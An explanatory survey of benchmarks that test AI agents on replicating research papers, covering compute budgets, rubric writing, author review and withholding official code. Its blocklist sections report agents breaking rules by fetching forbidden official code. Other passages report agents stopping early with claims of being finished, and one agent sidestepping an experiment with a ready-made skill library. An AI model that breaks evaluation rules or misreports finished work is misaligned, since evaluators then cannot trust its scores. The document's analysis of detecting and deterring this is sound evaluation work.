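The bands absorb many of these errors. The estimate for LayerNorm Scaling was much too low, but the agent still had enough compute because its budget was eight times the estimate. Papers near the top of a band have no such margin. Three are estimated at exactly 8 H100-hours and one at exactly 96, so if those estimates are right, the agent has no compute to spare for a failed attempt.

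### Running the experiment first

A builder can find many of these errors by running a small part of the experiment. The agent trained the LayerNorm Scaling model for 20,000 steps in about three GPU-hours, or roughly 0.55 seconds per step. Timing the first 100 steps would have taken about a minute and shown that the estimate was a third of the compute needed. This works best when official code exists, but a rough implementation with a model of the right size would also give a useful figure.

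It's better still to run a reference solution (a complete replication by someone the builder trusts) before giving the task to any agent. This measures the compute needed and shows that the target is achievable on the builder's hardware. Repeating it with several seeds also shows how much the result varies, which is a better basis for the tolerance than a standard 5%.

RECLAIM has no reference solutions. In 76 of its 400 runs, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the result varies with the seed and hardware. They chose not to replicate the papers themselves because it would take human effort and it would be difficult to confirm the intended procedure with every paper's authors.

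The computing for reference solutions would have been affordable. The estimates for all 100 targets add up to 1,154 H100-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at the $2 per hour that Salunkhe and colleagues use, compared with $4,835 for testing the four agents. The 67 Run and Retrain papers, where people could start from the official code, account for less than half of the 1,154 hours. Reference solutions for these papers would still have taken a lot of work, but they would have made many of the failures much easier to interpret.

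### Asking for a smaller version

Falck and colleagues gave every Replica task the same small budget, an hour on one seventh of an H200, so they didn't have to estimate each paper's requirements. RECLAIM's table rates an H200 as equal to an H100, so the budget is about 0.14 H100-hours if the slice has a seventh of the speed. SharpZO would fit within this budget at full size. But the median estimate among RECLAIM's 620 eligible papers is 3.95 H100-hours, about 28 times Replica's budget, even though these estimates are for the suitable configurations that need the least compute.

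If the original experiment doesn't fit, the agent has to decide what to shrink. It could use less data, a smaller model, fewer training steps or fewer comparisons, and a bad choice can remove the effect that the figure is supposed to show. Making these choices well is a useful research skill, and neither PaperBench nor RECLAIM tests it as directly.

It is hard to decide whether a small version of an experiment is faithful to the original. One task comes from the paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring a game world. The missing figure shows whether those skills help with new tasks. Inherent's agent, Faraday, ran a short exploration phase and then tested the skills it had learned. Claude's best attempt used a ready-made library of skills, including ones that solved the test tasks. Both approaches reduced the compute needed, but Claude's left out the learning that the experiment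 was meant to test. Falck and colleagues picked this example from the tasks where Faraday had its largest advantage, so it doesn't show how often Claude does this.

For four of the papers, Falck and colleagues asked authors to comment on Faraday's replications. The authors praised parts of the work, including a "nice and clever toy task design", but there was also a complaint that a problem was "probably too easy". If a problem is too easy, a good method and a bad one may both succeed, and the results then won't show which is better.

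Experts often disagree about such things. Falck and colleagues compared rankings of the same attempts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Two human experts' rankings had a tau of only 0.30, and Replica's judge scored 0.19 against the humans. These values are probably lower than usual because the researchers chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most. Still, they suggest a small difference between two Replica scores may depend on the choice of judge. RECLAIM's numerical targets leave less room for disagreement, although its grader also has to decide whether the agent ran the right experiment.

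It's also unclear whether agents that do well on small versions of experiments do well on full-sized ones. To test this, Falck and colleagues chose eight tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 estimated would need at most eight hours on eight B300 GPUs. By RECLAIM's conversion factors, that maximum is about 145 H100-hours, roughly 1,000 times Replica's normal budget. Faraday scored higher than Claude on average and on five of the eight tasks. But each agent had one attempt per task, and nobody had checked the judge against human ratings at this scale, so the result is weak evidence that skill on small versions transfers to full-sized experiments.

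## Working with the original authors to define requirements

After choosing the experiment, a builder has to write down what counts as replicating it. This is hard from the paper alone, because authors leave out settings and rarely say which of their results matter most. The authors could fill these gaps, but they may not reply, their time is limited, and they have an interest in how others judge their work. Some builders ask authors to check or even write the requirements. Others use outside experts or a language model instead.

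### How OpenAI wrote its rubrics

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors whose papers had passed their screening, and 20 agreed to help. They don't say how many of the other 22 refused and how many never answered. Matching the collaborators named in the acknowledgements to the papers' author lists shows that 13 were first authors, three were second authors and four were last authors. In machine learning, the first author has usually run most of the experiments, while the last is often the head of the research group and may never have worked on the code, so the collaborators probably differed in how much they could say about settings missing from their papers.

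Each rubric went through these steps:

1. Two research engineers read the paper and drafted the rubric.
2. OpenAI reviewed the draft internally, usually several times, to improve its structure and content.
3. The author, who worked under a formal agreement, checked the rubric for mistakes.
4. The engineers and the author resolved ambiguities in the paper's methods and results, often over several rounds of feedback.
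5. The engineers put the author's clarifications into the addendum.
6. The rubric got its final sign-off.

The engineers kept dividing requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The rubrics are long as a result, averaging 416 leaf requirements. Starace and colleagues expect that builders with a more reliable judge could stop dividing earlier and save some work.

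Each rubric took several weeks from first reading to sign-off and, including the addendum, "many tens of hours" of labour. Assuming 60 hours per paper at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assume for expert graders, each paper would have cost $6,000 and the whole benchmark $120,000. They also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to their standard, so a larger budget alone might not have added many more papers.

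### What an author can add

One entry in PaperBench's rubrics shows how specific the missing information can be. It belongs to the rubric for *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024), which trains simulated robots before their tasks are specified. An encoder network learns to turn examples of situations and their rewards into a compact description of a task, and other networks learn to act on any such description. The robot can then attempt a new task after seeing 32 examples.

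The encoder can't read a reward directly as a number. It first has to convert the number into one of a fixed set of learned symbols. In their preprint, Frans and colleagues say only that they discretise rewards "according to magnitude", and their table of settings lists 32 reward symbols. The rubric has a Code Development leaf that is much more precise. The code must rescale the reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down:

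$$\text{bin} = \lfloor 32 \times \text{rescaled reward} \rfloor$$

If rewards run from −1 to 1, a reward of 0 becomes 0.5 and goes into bin 16. A careful reader could guess that there are 32 bins, but not that they have equal widths. Bins that each hold the same number of rewards would also sort them by magnitude. An agent that used such bins might have a working method and still fail the leaf.

That would be fair if the addendum contains the rule, because the agent would only have to follow it. Otherwise, passing the leaf depends partly on luck. Kevin Frans is one of the authors who checked the rubrics, but Starace and colleagues don't say whether the rule came from him or from the official code.

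The rule also mishandles one small case. The highest possible reward gives 32, which is a 33rd bin because the count starts at 0. Frans and colleagues cap some of their training rewards at exactly 1, so this can happen in practice, and the code has to handle that value separately. Even a rubric that an author has checked can contain mistakes of this kind.

Authors can also help decide how much each requirement matters. PaperBench's weights are supposed to reflect importance rather than difficulty, and they can change the score considerably. Suppose a rubric has three main branches, with a weight of 1 for setting up the data, 3 for implementing the methods and 2 for matching the results. An agent that earns 100% for the data, 60% for the methods and nothing for the results scores 47%. If the author persuades the engineers to raise the weight of the results to 4, the same work scores 35%. An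 author's judgement about weights is better informed than a stranger's, but it doesn't make them correct, and Starace and colleagues concede that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid.

Finally, an author can say which parts of the paper to leave out. Frans and colleagues compare their method with five others in three families of simulated environments, and some of these comparisons matter more to their claim than others. OpenAI listed such exclusions in the addendum. For some papers, it also wrote a second addendum with reference information for grading, which only the judge receives. This can make grading more accurate, but a builder has to make sure it doesn't add requirements that can't be worked out from the material the agent is given.

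### Authors who write the tasks

ReplicationBench, the set of astrophysics tasks, gave authors a larger role. Ye and colleagues invited several research communities to submit papers and approached other authors whose papers they wanted. They sought permission for all 20 papers and accepted a paper only if one of its authors would work closely with them. The papers' authors wrote most of the 111 tasks and supplied their source code.

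In every task, the agent has to produce one or more numbers. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. One of the hardest is to rebuild the force calculation in Abacus, a program that simulates how gravity moves matter through the universe, and find the calculation's typical error. The instructions give the formula for short-range forces, the number of cells along each side of the grid and the conversion between two ways of measuring a smoothing distance. Without these details, an agent could easily build a slightly different calculation and get a different error.

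In ReplicationBench, the agent starts with much of what the author knows, while in PaperBench some of that knowledge may appear only in the hidden rubric. Giving the agent this knowledge makes failures easier to interpret, but it also means that the author has already decided which calculations matter and often how to carry them out. A high score on ReplicationBench is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can plan a replication by itself.

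Authors also set the tolerance for each answer, because they know which of their numbers should match exactly and which depend on random sampling. RECLAIM's standard margin of 5% applies to both, so it would accept a count of stars that was wrong by 43,000.

One drawback of having many writers is that they work differently. Ye and colleagues gave their writers detailed guidance, but report that they still varied in how they rated difficulty and divided papers into tasks. If an agent scores higher on one paper than on another, the first paper's writer may have written easier tasks.

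### Experts who solve the task first

Builders can also replace authors with other experts in the field. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes 93 tasks that the company UniPat AI built from papers in 12 areas of science and engineering, such as antennas, materials and robotics. Agents have to use each field's specialist software and often have to make choices about physics that the paper doesn't specify.

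The procedure has nine steps. An expert chooses a paper, picks a claim and defines what the replication should cover, including which other methods are acceptable. The expert then sets up the software, writes the agent's instructions and carries out the replication. The expert writes the rubric only after this private reference solution has run from start to finish. The rubric gives the evidence, tolerance and weight for each item.

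The expert next reruns the reference solution on a clean copy of the system to find any missing files or hidden setup. To test the rubric, the builders score a successful attempt, a partly successful one and an invalid one, and check that the scores differ as they should. Two other experts then review the whole task. The expert returns to the rubric if they find a fault in the grading, or to the first stage if the fault is in the scope, the software or the reference solution.

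Wu and colleagues don't mention involving the papers' authors. Writing a reference solution can partly replace asking an author, because an expert can't finish it without noticing which settings are missing. It may even be a better way to find them, since an author could forget to mention a setting that seems obvious. But it doesn't show what the authors did. If the expert fills a gap with a sensible value that differs from the original, the rubric may test the expert's version of the experiment. This matters little if the claim is that one design works better than another, but more if the agent has to match an exact number.

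UniPat's experts, who had doctoral-level training, spent more than 1,000 hours on the benchmark, or about ten hours per task. That seems to be far less time per task than PaperBench took, apparently because each task covers one key experiment instead of a whole paper, and not because UniPat worked without authors. The rubrics have 34 items on average, so the experts spent about 19 minutes per item, compared with OpenAI's 9 minutes or so per leaf if PaperBench's rubrics took 60 hours each.

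### Requirements written by models

For Replica, Falck and colleagues wrote one short set of instructions and had Claude Opus 4.7 use it to produce a rubric for each of 310 tasks. They didn't show Claude the figure that the agent had to recreate, because they wanted the rubric to focus on the paper's claims and not on details such as the range of an axis or exact values.

A model that reads only the paper can't supply a setting that the authors left out. This is a smaller problem for Replica than it would be for PaperBench, because most Replica tasks call for a reduced experiment with different settings anyway. Falck and colleagues also want agents to practise filling gaps, so they have less reason to fill the gaps themselves.

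Four groups of authors commented on Faraday's work, but only after it had finished. Commenting takes far less of an author's time than writing a rubric, and authors can notice problems that a general set of criteria might miss. One comment was that some calculations contained "unnecessarily convoluted code". Another was that the agent's implementation "more closely follows equation (1) in the paper", which may mean that the authors' own code departs from the equation. A builder would want to know about such a difference before writing the requirements.

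In RECLAIM, the MiniMax agent that sorted the papers also proposed each match target, and the human audit mainly covered the released materials and the computing estimates. Salunkhe and colleagues describe no contact with the papers' authors. If the MiniMax agent proposed the wrong target for a paper, all four agents in the test would have pursued the wrong result. But a person can check one target against the paper much faster than a rubric with hundreds of leaves, so this approach suits RECLAIM better than it would suit PaperBench.

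Ye and colleagues tried a similar approach in an extension of ReplicationBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to ten tasks for each of 11 papers, and experts reviewed the tasks and kept 58. All 11 papers came with software that regenerates the main results whenever someone compiles the manuscript. The code contains the settings that the text omits, which partly makes up for not working with an author.

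*Paper2Code* (2025), which is about generating a code repository from a paper, uses the most automated method. If a paper has no official code, a language model reads the paper, identifies the key components, ranks them by severity and criticises how the generated code implements them. This needs no human labour for each paper. But the model chooses the requirements while grading, so two submissions for the same paper may have to meet different requirements.

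### The case against relying on authors

Working with authors tends to keep a benchmark small. PaperBench and ReplicationBench each have 20 papers, while RECLAIM and Replica have 100 and PaperBenchX has 93. For estimating how an agent would do on other papers, the number of papers matters more than the number of requirements, because the requirements for one paper aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands the method may fail hundreds of them at once. If scores vary between papers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 4.5 points with 20 papers and 2 points with 100. Starace and colleagues argue that the number of papers is misleading because PaperBench's rubrics test thousands of separate requirements, which is true if the aim is to measure performance on those 20 papers.

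Authors who agree to help may also differ from those who decline, for example by having tidier code or more confidence that their results will replicate. The filter on affiliation removed most papers from companies before OpenAI contacted anyone. Suppose each of the 42 authors represented a different paper, and an agent would score 40% on the papers of those who agreed and 30% on the rest. PaperBench would report 40%, when the average for all 42 was 35%. The true difference could be larger, smaller or in the other direction, since authors may decline because they are busy. A builder could investigate this with modest effort by setting one RECLAIM-style target for every paper, including those whose authors declined, and comparing scores between the two groups.

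Authors also have a conflict of interest. People may doubt a paper that agents can't replicate, so its author has a reason to prefer requirements that are easy to meet or that focus on the strongest results. In the robot paper, for example, Frans and colleagues' method averages 57 out of 100 and the next best averages 33, but two of the older methods beat it on both speed-control tests. The rubric has only seven Result Match leaves, and an author could sincerely believe that the results where the method wins deserve most of them. Nothing suggests that Frans influenced the rubric in this way.

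OpenAI's procedure limits the problem, because engineers write the first draft and the target results come from the paper. An author would have to argue for a change, and the engineers could refuse. Authors have more freedom in ReplicationBench, where they mostly choose the tasks and set the tolerances. It would be safer to have an expert from outside the team review these choices, as UniPat does.

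The objection that authors supply knowledge that isn't in the paper is harder to answer. An agent that scores well with an addendum can replicate a paper with the authors' help, but its score may overstate how well it could work from the published literature, where nobody has prepared a list of clarifications. Without the addendum, though, an agent could score low because the paper leaves out details. Human researchers also write to authors when they get stuck, although they don't always get an answer. A builder could run the same agent with and without the addendum to measure how much it depends on the authors' help.

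Authors can be wrong about their own experiments, too. Starace and colleagues found bugs in some of the official code. If an author bases the requirements on the code, a bug could become a requirement, and an agent that correctly followed the paper would lose marks. Running a reference solution written from the paper would catch some of these cases, because its results would differ from those of the official code.

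Despite these problems, author review seems worth the effort when rubrics cover the implementation in detail, as PaperBench's do. Without it, the engineers would have to guess at hundreds of details, and wrong guesses would penalise agents for good work. When the agent only has to recover one published number, author review adds less, and the money is probably better spent on a reference solution.

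### How good are model-written requirements?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of author-written and model-written requirements for the same papers. The closest evidence from OpenAI is a brief report of preliminary experiments, in which Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were excellent at explaining and summarising papers but struggled to write a reliable rubric from beginning to end, even with a lot of work on the prompts. The models' rubrics were also so complex that they were hard to review and correct. The researchers thought that people and models might do better together, for example with models criticising rubrics. These experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

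Falck and colleagues tested whether Claude's rubrics helped by comparing their judge with a version that had no rubrics, only the same general instructions for every task, similar to those they gave human raters. The judge with rubrics agreed slightly better with people, with a Kendall's tau of 0.19 against 0.15. It was also more consistent, as two sets of its own rankings agreed at 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the version without rubrics.

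Consistency is valuable for training an agent, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Agreement with people improved only slightly. The raters were researchers who hadn't written the papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an author would have chosen the same requirements.

ReplicationBench has both kinds of task, but they come from different papers. The papers in the extension also had unusually complete software. If agents scored higher on the tasks written by Gemini, readers couldn't tell whether the tasks or the papers were easier.

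A proper comparison would have an author and a model each write a rubric for the same paper, then grade the same set of submissions with both. The builder could count the requirements that appear in only one rubric and check whether both rank the submissions the same way. A second author's independent rubric would help, since two authors might disagree with each other as much as with the model. OpenAI's private tasks would suit this comparison better than the 20 public ones, whose rubrics a current model may have seen in training.

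## Withholding the official code

An agent given the official code needs to install it, find the right script and run it with the right settings, while an agent without the code first has to turn the paper's description into working software. A builder has to decide which of these skills the score should measure. Starace and colleagues withheld the code in PaperBench because they wanted to know whether agents can write and run complex experiments from scratch, and CORE-Bench already tested the use of existing research code.

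CORE-Bench has since become so easy that accuracy no longer separates the best agents. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, use its hard version as their example of a saturated benchmark. They argue that it can still show, for example, how efficient and reliable agents are and whether they take shortcuts.

Withholding the code makes the task less like everyday research. Salunkhe and colleagues found released code for about 77% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers that they fully verified, and a person checking one of those papers would normally start from the code. A builder measuring how well agents can check published work should therefore supply it. Withholding the code makes more sense for estimating how well agents could do new research, because nobody has written the code for a new idea yet.

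### PaperBench's blocklist

PaperBench gives its agents internet access because they have to download packages, datasets and pretrained models. Each paper has a blocklist that covers the authors' repository and any other replications on the web. Agents are told that using the paper's codebase, or anything else on the list, counts as cheating.

Other public code is allowed. For example, an agent replicating the paper by Frans and colleagues may use public implementations of the older methods in the paper's comparison, unless those implementations are on the list. The agent only has to write the paper's own contribution from scratch.

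OpenAI enforces the rule after the run. A program searches the agent's log for the listed addresses and records each match with a few lines of the log around it. A person then reads these excerpts to decide whether the agent used a forbidden resource. If the agent did, the whole submission scores zero.

Starace and colleagues found 10 violations in 646 runs, or 1.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for six, DeepSeek-R1 for three and GPT-4o for one. The other three models, including the two with the highest scores, had none. Six of the ten violations involved two papers, the one by Frans and colleagues and one on forgetting in reinforcement learning. The code for these papers may be easier to find, but ten cases are too few to tell.

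The zeros probably made little difference to the three models' averages, which were 6% or lower. They would matter more for a strong agent. If an agent averages 60% with one run on each of the 20 papers, a single disqualification lowers its score by 3 points. Violations are therefore worth reporting separately, so that readers can tell a rule-breaking agent from a weak one. The UK AI Security Institute's *PaperBench Scoring Design* describes a version of the benchmark that makes this easier, because it scores the address check as a separate component, next to the clean rerun and the judge.

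Starace and colleagues applied the same rule to the machine learning PhDs and PhD students they hired for comparison. These people could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot but not the websites on the blocklist.

Anyone else who runs PaperBench has to enforce the rule themselves. *DeepRepro* (2026), which presents an agent for turning papers into code, keeps the rule for all the agents in its comparison. But some of the scores come from earlier publications, so the comparison is fair only if every team enforced the rule equally well.

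### What a search for addresses can establish

A match shows that a listed address appears in the log, but the agent may never have opened the page. An agent that prints the blocklist to the screen puts every address on it into the log. Many papers give the address of their own code, so an agent can trigger a match just by reading the paper. The program therefore saves the surrounding lines so that a human reviewer can tell whether the address appears with a download command or only in a list of links.

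If the search finds nothing, that is weaker evidence, because it covers only the addresses someone thought to list. Other people may have copied the official repository to their own accounts or posted a replication after OpenAI compiled the list. Anyone who publishes an agent's submission to the benchmark adds to this problem by putting another replication online.

A blocklist of addresses can also miss packages. The authors may have released their method as an installable library, or the maintainers of a popular library may have added it, so an agent could install an implementation without visiting any listed address. Whether this should count as a violation isn't always clear, because an agent may need the library for something else. A builder should decide what is allowed before the first run, for example by listing forbidden packages or functions along with the addresses. A blocklist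 can't stop a model from using code it memorised in training.

The 10 cases are therefore a minimum. To estimate how many violations the search misses, a builder could have people read a random sample of complete logs. If they read 100 and find no violations, the true rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. Software could also compare each submission with the official code and flag long identical passages. This would catch copied code wherever it came from, but a person would have to check the matches, because programs built on the same library often share standard sections.

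### Closing or filtering the network

Cutting an agent off from the internet is the surest way to keep it away from a website. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this in a benchmark of 48 computer science tasks, nearly all built from published papers and their code. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach only one other program, the driver. The driver forwards requests to the agent's language model and passes the agent's work to a judge in a separate sandbox. The agent can't download the official code because the driver provides no route to it.

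If the sandbox is offline, the builder has to supply everything else the agent needs. An offline version of PaperBench would need the datasets, pretrained models and packages for all 20 papers, both for the agent's attempt and for the clean rerun. Some papers also need a connection to an online model. If the sandbox contains only the packages the authors used, the agent can infer something about their method. A good attempt may also fail because the sandbox lacks a package that the agent could reasonably want.

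Supplying a prepared environment also removes part of the work. In RECLAIM, agents install the software themselves, and Salunkhe and colleagues found that installation was the main cause of failure in 24 of 400 runs. A builder may be glad to avoid those failures, since many are poor evidence about research ability, but the task is then easier than starting from only the paper.

A less drastic option is a proxy, a server that all the agent's traffic has to pass through. The builder can set it to block every site except those on an allowlist, such as a package index and a dataset host. But many sites that the agent needs also host material it shouldn't see. GitHub, for example, hosts both the official code for many papers and software that their experiments depend on. Because web traffic is encrypted, a simple proxy can filter by site but not by page. To allow only some pages, the builder would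 have to decrypt the traffic or copy the permitted files to a private server, and then keep that setup working for every paper.

The proxy could instead block only the addresses on PaperBench's list. This has the same gaps as the log search, but an agent that accidentally follows a search result to the official repository would get an error message and could carry on, whereas under the current rules it might lose its whole score. For a builder who wants to leave the web open, it seems best to have the proxy block known addresses during the run and have people review the logs afterwards.

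### Removing part of a working repository

A builder can also give the agent the official repository with the important part removed. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) does this for AutoExperiment, a benchmark based on four machine learning papers. The team chose papers that other researchers had replicated for an annual reproducibility challenge, then set up the software and confirmed that the code still produced the published results.

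They picked 85 functions that the experiments depend on, averaging 26 lines each. They then replaced the contents of one to five of these functions at a time with an error message. The agent gets the incomplete repository, the commands that start the experiments, and the paper with all numerical results removed from the text. It has to write the missing functions, run the commands and report the numbers. To pass, it must get every number within 5% of the original code's result.

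The target comes from running the code, so the builder knows it's achievable. Kim and colleagues could also shorten long training runs without guessing what the shorter version should produce. Runs with GPT-4o took only 11 minutes on average.

The drawback is that the rest of the repository reveals a lot about the missing part. The agent can see each function's name and inputs, and how other code uses the output. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without access to the paper. With one function missing, it did fairly well without the paper, but the paper mattered more as they removed more functions. A task with a single short gap is therefore closer to code completion than to replication. The method also works only for papers with good official code, and Kim and colleagues chose well-documented repositories that closely matched the papers.

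FrontierCS 2 removes a larger part, the paper's whole contribution. One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for faster video generation. Mang and colleagues deleted the central class and three of its routines, which average each cluster of data, choose which pairs of clusters to compute, and compute those pairs and estimate the others. The rest of the program still calls the deleted functions. The agent has to write them, and it may edit only the files that contained them.

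Here too, the deleted code is a ready-made reference solution, which RECLAIM lacks. Mang and colleagues keep it private and measure its performance to set the passing thresholds. For SVG-EAR, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the original's time and keep image quality close to the original's on three measures.

But an agent in FrontierCS 2 has to beat the original, and it can use a different method. In a task about looking up database entries privately, the model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced part of the authors' scheme with two checksums, which made each lookup smaller, and it passed. In a replication task, this would be a departure from the paper. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of the tasks, but the share of the same contributions that it could rebuild as described might be higher or lower.

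### Hiding the result or choosing papers without code

Replica hides the answer, a results figure, instead of the method. This takes little work to set up, because a model finds and removes the figures and people only check the outcome. Kim and colleagues went further and removed the numbers from the text. In Replica, the text may still describe the result, and the agent needs some of that description to know what claim it is testing.

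An online agent can still reach the official code after a figure is removed, so the judge has to enforce any rule about the code. Replica's judge can read the full record of the agent's actions, but honesty is only one of the five marks that Falck and colleagues average, so a zero for honesty lowers the score by at most 0.2 unless the judge also reduces the other marks. PaperBench's penalty is much harsher. A builder who wants to deter cheating in an agent trained on these scores should probably make the penalty large enough that cheating can never produce a net gain in score.

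A builder can also use papers whose authors never released code, as RECLAIM does in its Reimplement tier. The agent can then have full internet access without finding an official repository. Other people may still have posted replications, and the authors may release their code later, so the builder has to check for both again before each round of testing.

Papers without official code are harder to find and harder to turn into good tasks. The builder can't look up a missing setting or quickly run the experiment to check the target, so they have to ask the authors or write a reference solution from the paper.

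### What access to the code is worth

RECLAIM's results give some idea of how much agents benefit from released materials:

| Tier | What the authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | Data only | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

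Across all four agents, 13 of 132 runs on Reimplement papers succeeded (10%), compared with 60 of 268 on papers with code (22%). Even with code, every agent failed on most papers. This contrasts with results on CORE-Bench, but its builders kept only papers whose code worked, and Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost.

The evidence that code helps is stronger than the evidence that trained weights help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 4 of the 33 Reimplement papers, and the difference between this result and its result on Run papers is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between its Run and Retrain results could easily be due to chance. The other three agents' success rates in those two tiers were within nine points of each other, and three of the four agents got higher average grades on Retrain papers than on Run papers.

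The run records suggest how code helps. The agent ran the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs that Salunkhe and colleagues classified. Without such a script, an agent has to decide how the parts fit together and has no working version to compare with its own. On Reimplement papers, the most common mistake was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This was the main failure in 38 of the 132 runs. In another ten runs, the agent never started an experiment, which happened only once on Run papers.

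Released materials can also mislead. In 18 of 136 runs on Run papers, the agent's main failure was measuring the wrong released item, such as a different trained model. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text.

Each tier contains different papers, so the difference between 41% and 15% isn't due to access alone. Authors who release code may describe their methods more clearly, and agents may have seen the released code in training. Either would make the difference larger than the effect of access.

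AutoExperiment avoids this problem by removing different amounts of code from the same four papers. The table shows how often agents passed with one and two functions missing. The last column is the square of the first rate, which is the pass rate to expect with two functions missing if an agent's success on one were independent of its success on the other.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Expected with two missing |
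|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models passed almost nothing. Kim and colleagues conclude that moving from running code to writing it is hard even for the best models of the time. But the last column shows that the scoring explains most of the drop. A run passes only if every result is right, so each extra function is another chance to fail everything. Partial credit like PaperBench's would give a much more gradual decline. The limits of 30 minutes, 50 actions and $1 of model use also stayed the same however much code was missing, which may have hurt agents more when they had more to write.

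Agents do worse with less code on both benchmarks, but neither shows how much worse a current frontier model would do. AutoExperiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, and it removes much less code than a whole repository.

A direct test would give the same agent the same papers twice, once with the official code and once with that code blocklisted. RECLAIM's 33 Retrain papers would suit this well, because the agent has to train the model in both cases and the targets and computing budgets already exist. With so few papers, one run per condition would detect only a large effect, so the builder would need several runs per condition.

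## Setting GPU, time and money budgets for a run

An agent that writes a paper's code from scratch needs time to write and debug it, a GPU to run it on, and money for the language model behind the agent. A builder has five budgets to set, and an agent can run out of one while it has plenty of the others. OpenAI chose these for its own PaperBench experiments:

| Budget | What it limits | OpenAI's choice |
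|---|---|---|
| Clock time | The length of the run, including the model's thinking time | 12 hours |
| GPU | The type and number of processors, or the hours of use | One A10 |
| Paid API credit | Online models and services that the experiments call | $1,000 |
| Model tokens | The text that the agent's own model reads and writes, which providers charge for | No separate cap |
| Clean rerun | How long the submission's script may take on a fresh machine | 12 hours on an A10 |

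These limits aren't part of PaperBench's rules, which don't restrict time or computing. Starace and colleagues chose 12 hours for practical reasons and only encourage other teams to report what they used. Under the rules, developers should supply keys for any online services the agent needs, because the benchmark isn't meant to test whether an agent can open an account.

A builder also has to define what counts towards each limit. OpenAI didn't count the time its agents spent retrying requests when the model provider's servers were busy. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues don't count time spent waiting in the queue for a GPU or installing software on a machine without one. Once the agent holds a GPU, they count every minute until the agent releases it, even if the GPU is idle while the model reasons or fixes a typing error.

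OpenAI's time limit on the clean rerun made no difference to the scores. The agents' scripts all finished, and they took 5.5 minutes on average, less than 1% of the time allowed, mostly because the agents had put so few experiments in them. If agents do long training runs, the rerun has to repeat them, so its time limit should be at least as long as the agent's original run, on the same type of GPU.

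### How the limits differ

Later teams have used PaperBench with quite different limits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, tested AiScientist, a team of agents that share notes and results through files. Each run had 24 hours and an H20 GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 on an A10. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a library of techniques and working code, taken from related papers, that agents can consult. The researchers tested it on five PaperBench papers, graded only the code, and stopped OpenAI's two agents after an hour.

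*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a four-hour limit for a related task. It turns 90 papers from Nature-family journals into problems where the agent gets the data but not the paper's method, and has to match or beat the published result.

| Tests | Time per run | GPU | Rerun of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | 12 hours (36 in one experiment) | One A10 | Up to 12 hours |
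| PaperBench, Chen and colleagues | 24 hours | One H20 | Yes |
| PaperBench code only, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | 1 hour | None required | No |
| RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues | No clock limit, but at most 300 rounds of tool use | 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours | No |
| Replica, Falck and colleagues | 1 hour | One seventh of an H200 | If the judge chooses, within its own 10 minutes |
| NatureBench, Wang and colleagues | 4 hours | None, one RTX 3090 or 4090, or one A800, depending on the task | No, a hidden test scores the agent's output |

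By RECLAIM's conversion factors, 12 hours on an A10 equal about 1.6 H100-hours, so OpenAI's agents were asked to replicate a whole paper with a fifth of RECLAIM's smallest GPU budget.

Scores from runs with such different limits can't be compared. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 24.4% on PaperBench in OpenAI's tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 29.5% with the much newer GPT-5.5 in tests by Chen and colleagues. But Codex had twice as much time and a GPU that can hold larger models, and a different language model graded its work. Any of these could explain part of the five-point difference or hide a larger one.

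The number of attempts also matters. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* reports the best of three runs for each paper, while OpenAI reports the average of three. If OpenAI had counted only the best run on each paper, o1 would have scored 29.8% instead of 24.4%.

A fixed number of points per hour can't correct for the time limit either, because some agents gain much more from extra time than others. OpenAI's comparison between o1 and human experts is the clearest example.

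### An agent and people over two days

In OpenAI's first tests, agents could end a run at any time. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, reporting that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. So Starace and colleagues built a second version of the agent, IterativeAgent, which couldn't stop before the time was up and was told to take one small step at a time. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the new instructions to suit OpenAI's models.

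They then gave o1 36 hours, which raised its score only to 26.0%. The scores for each kind of leaf show where the small gain came from:

| Score on each kind of leaf | o1, 12 hours | o1, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 43.3% | 42.4% |
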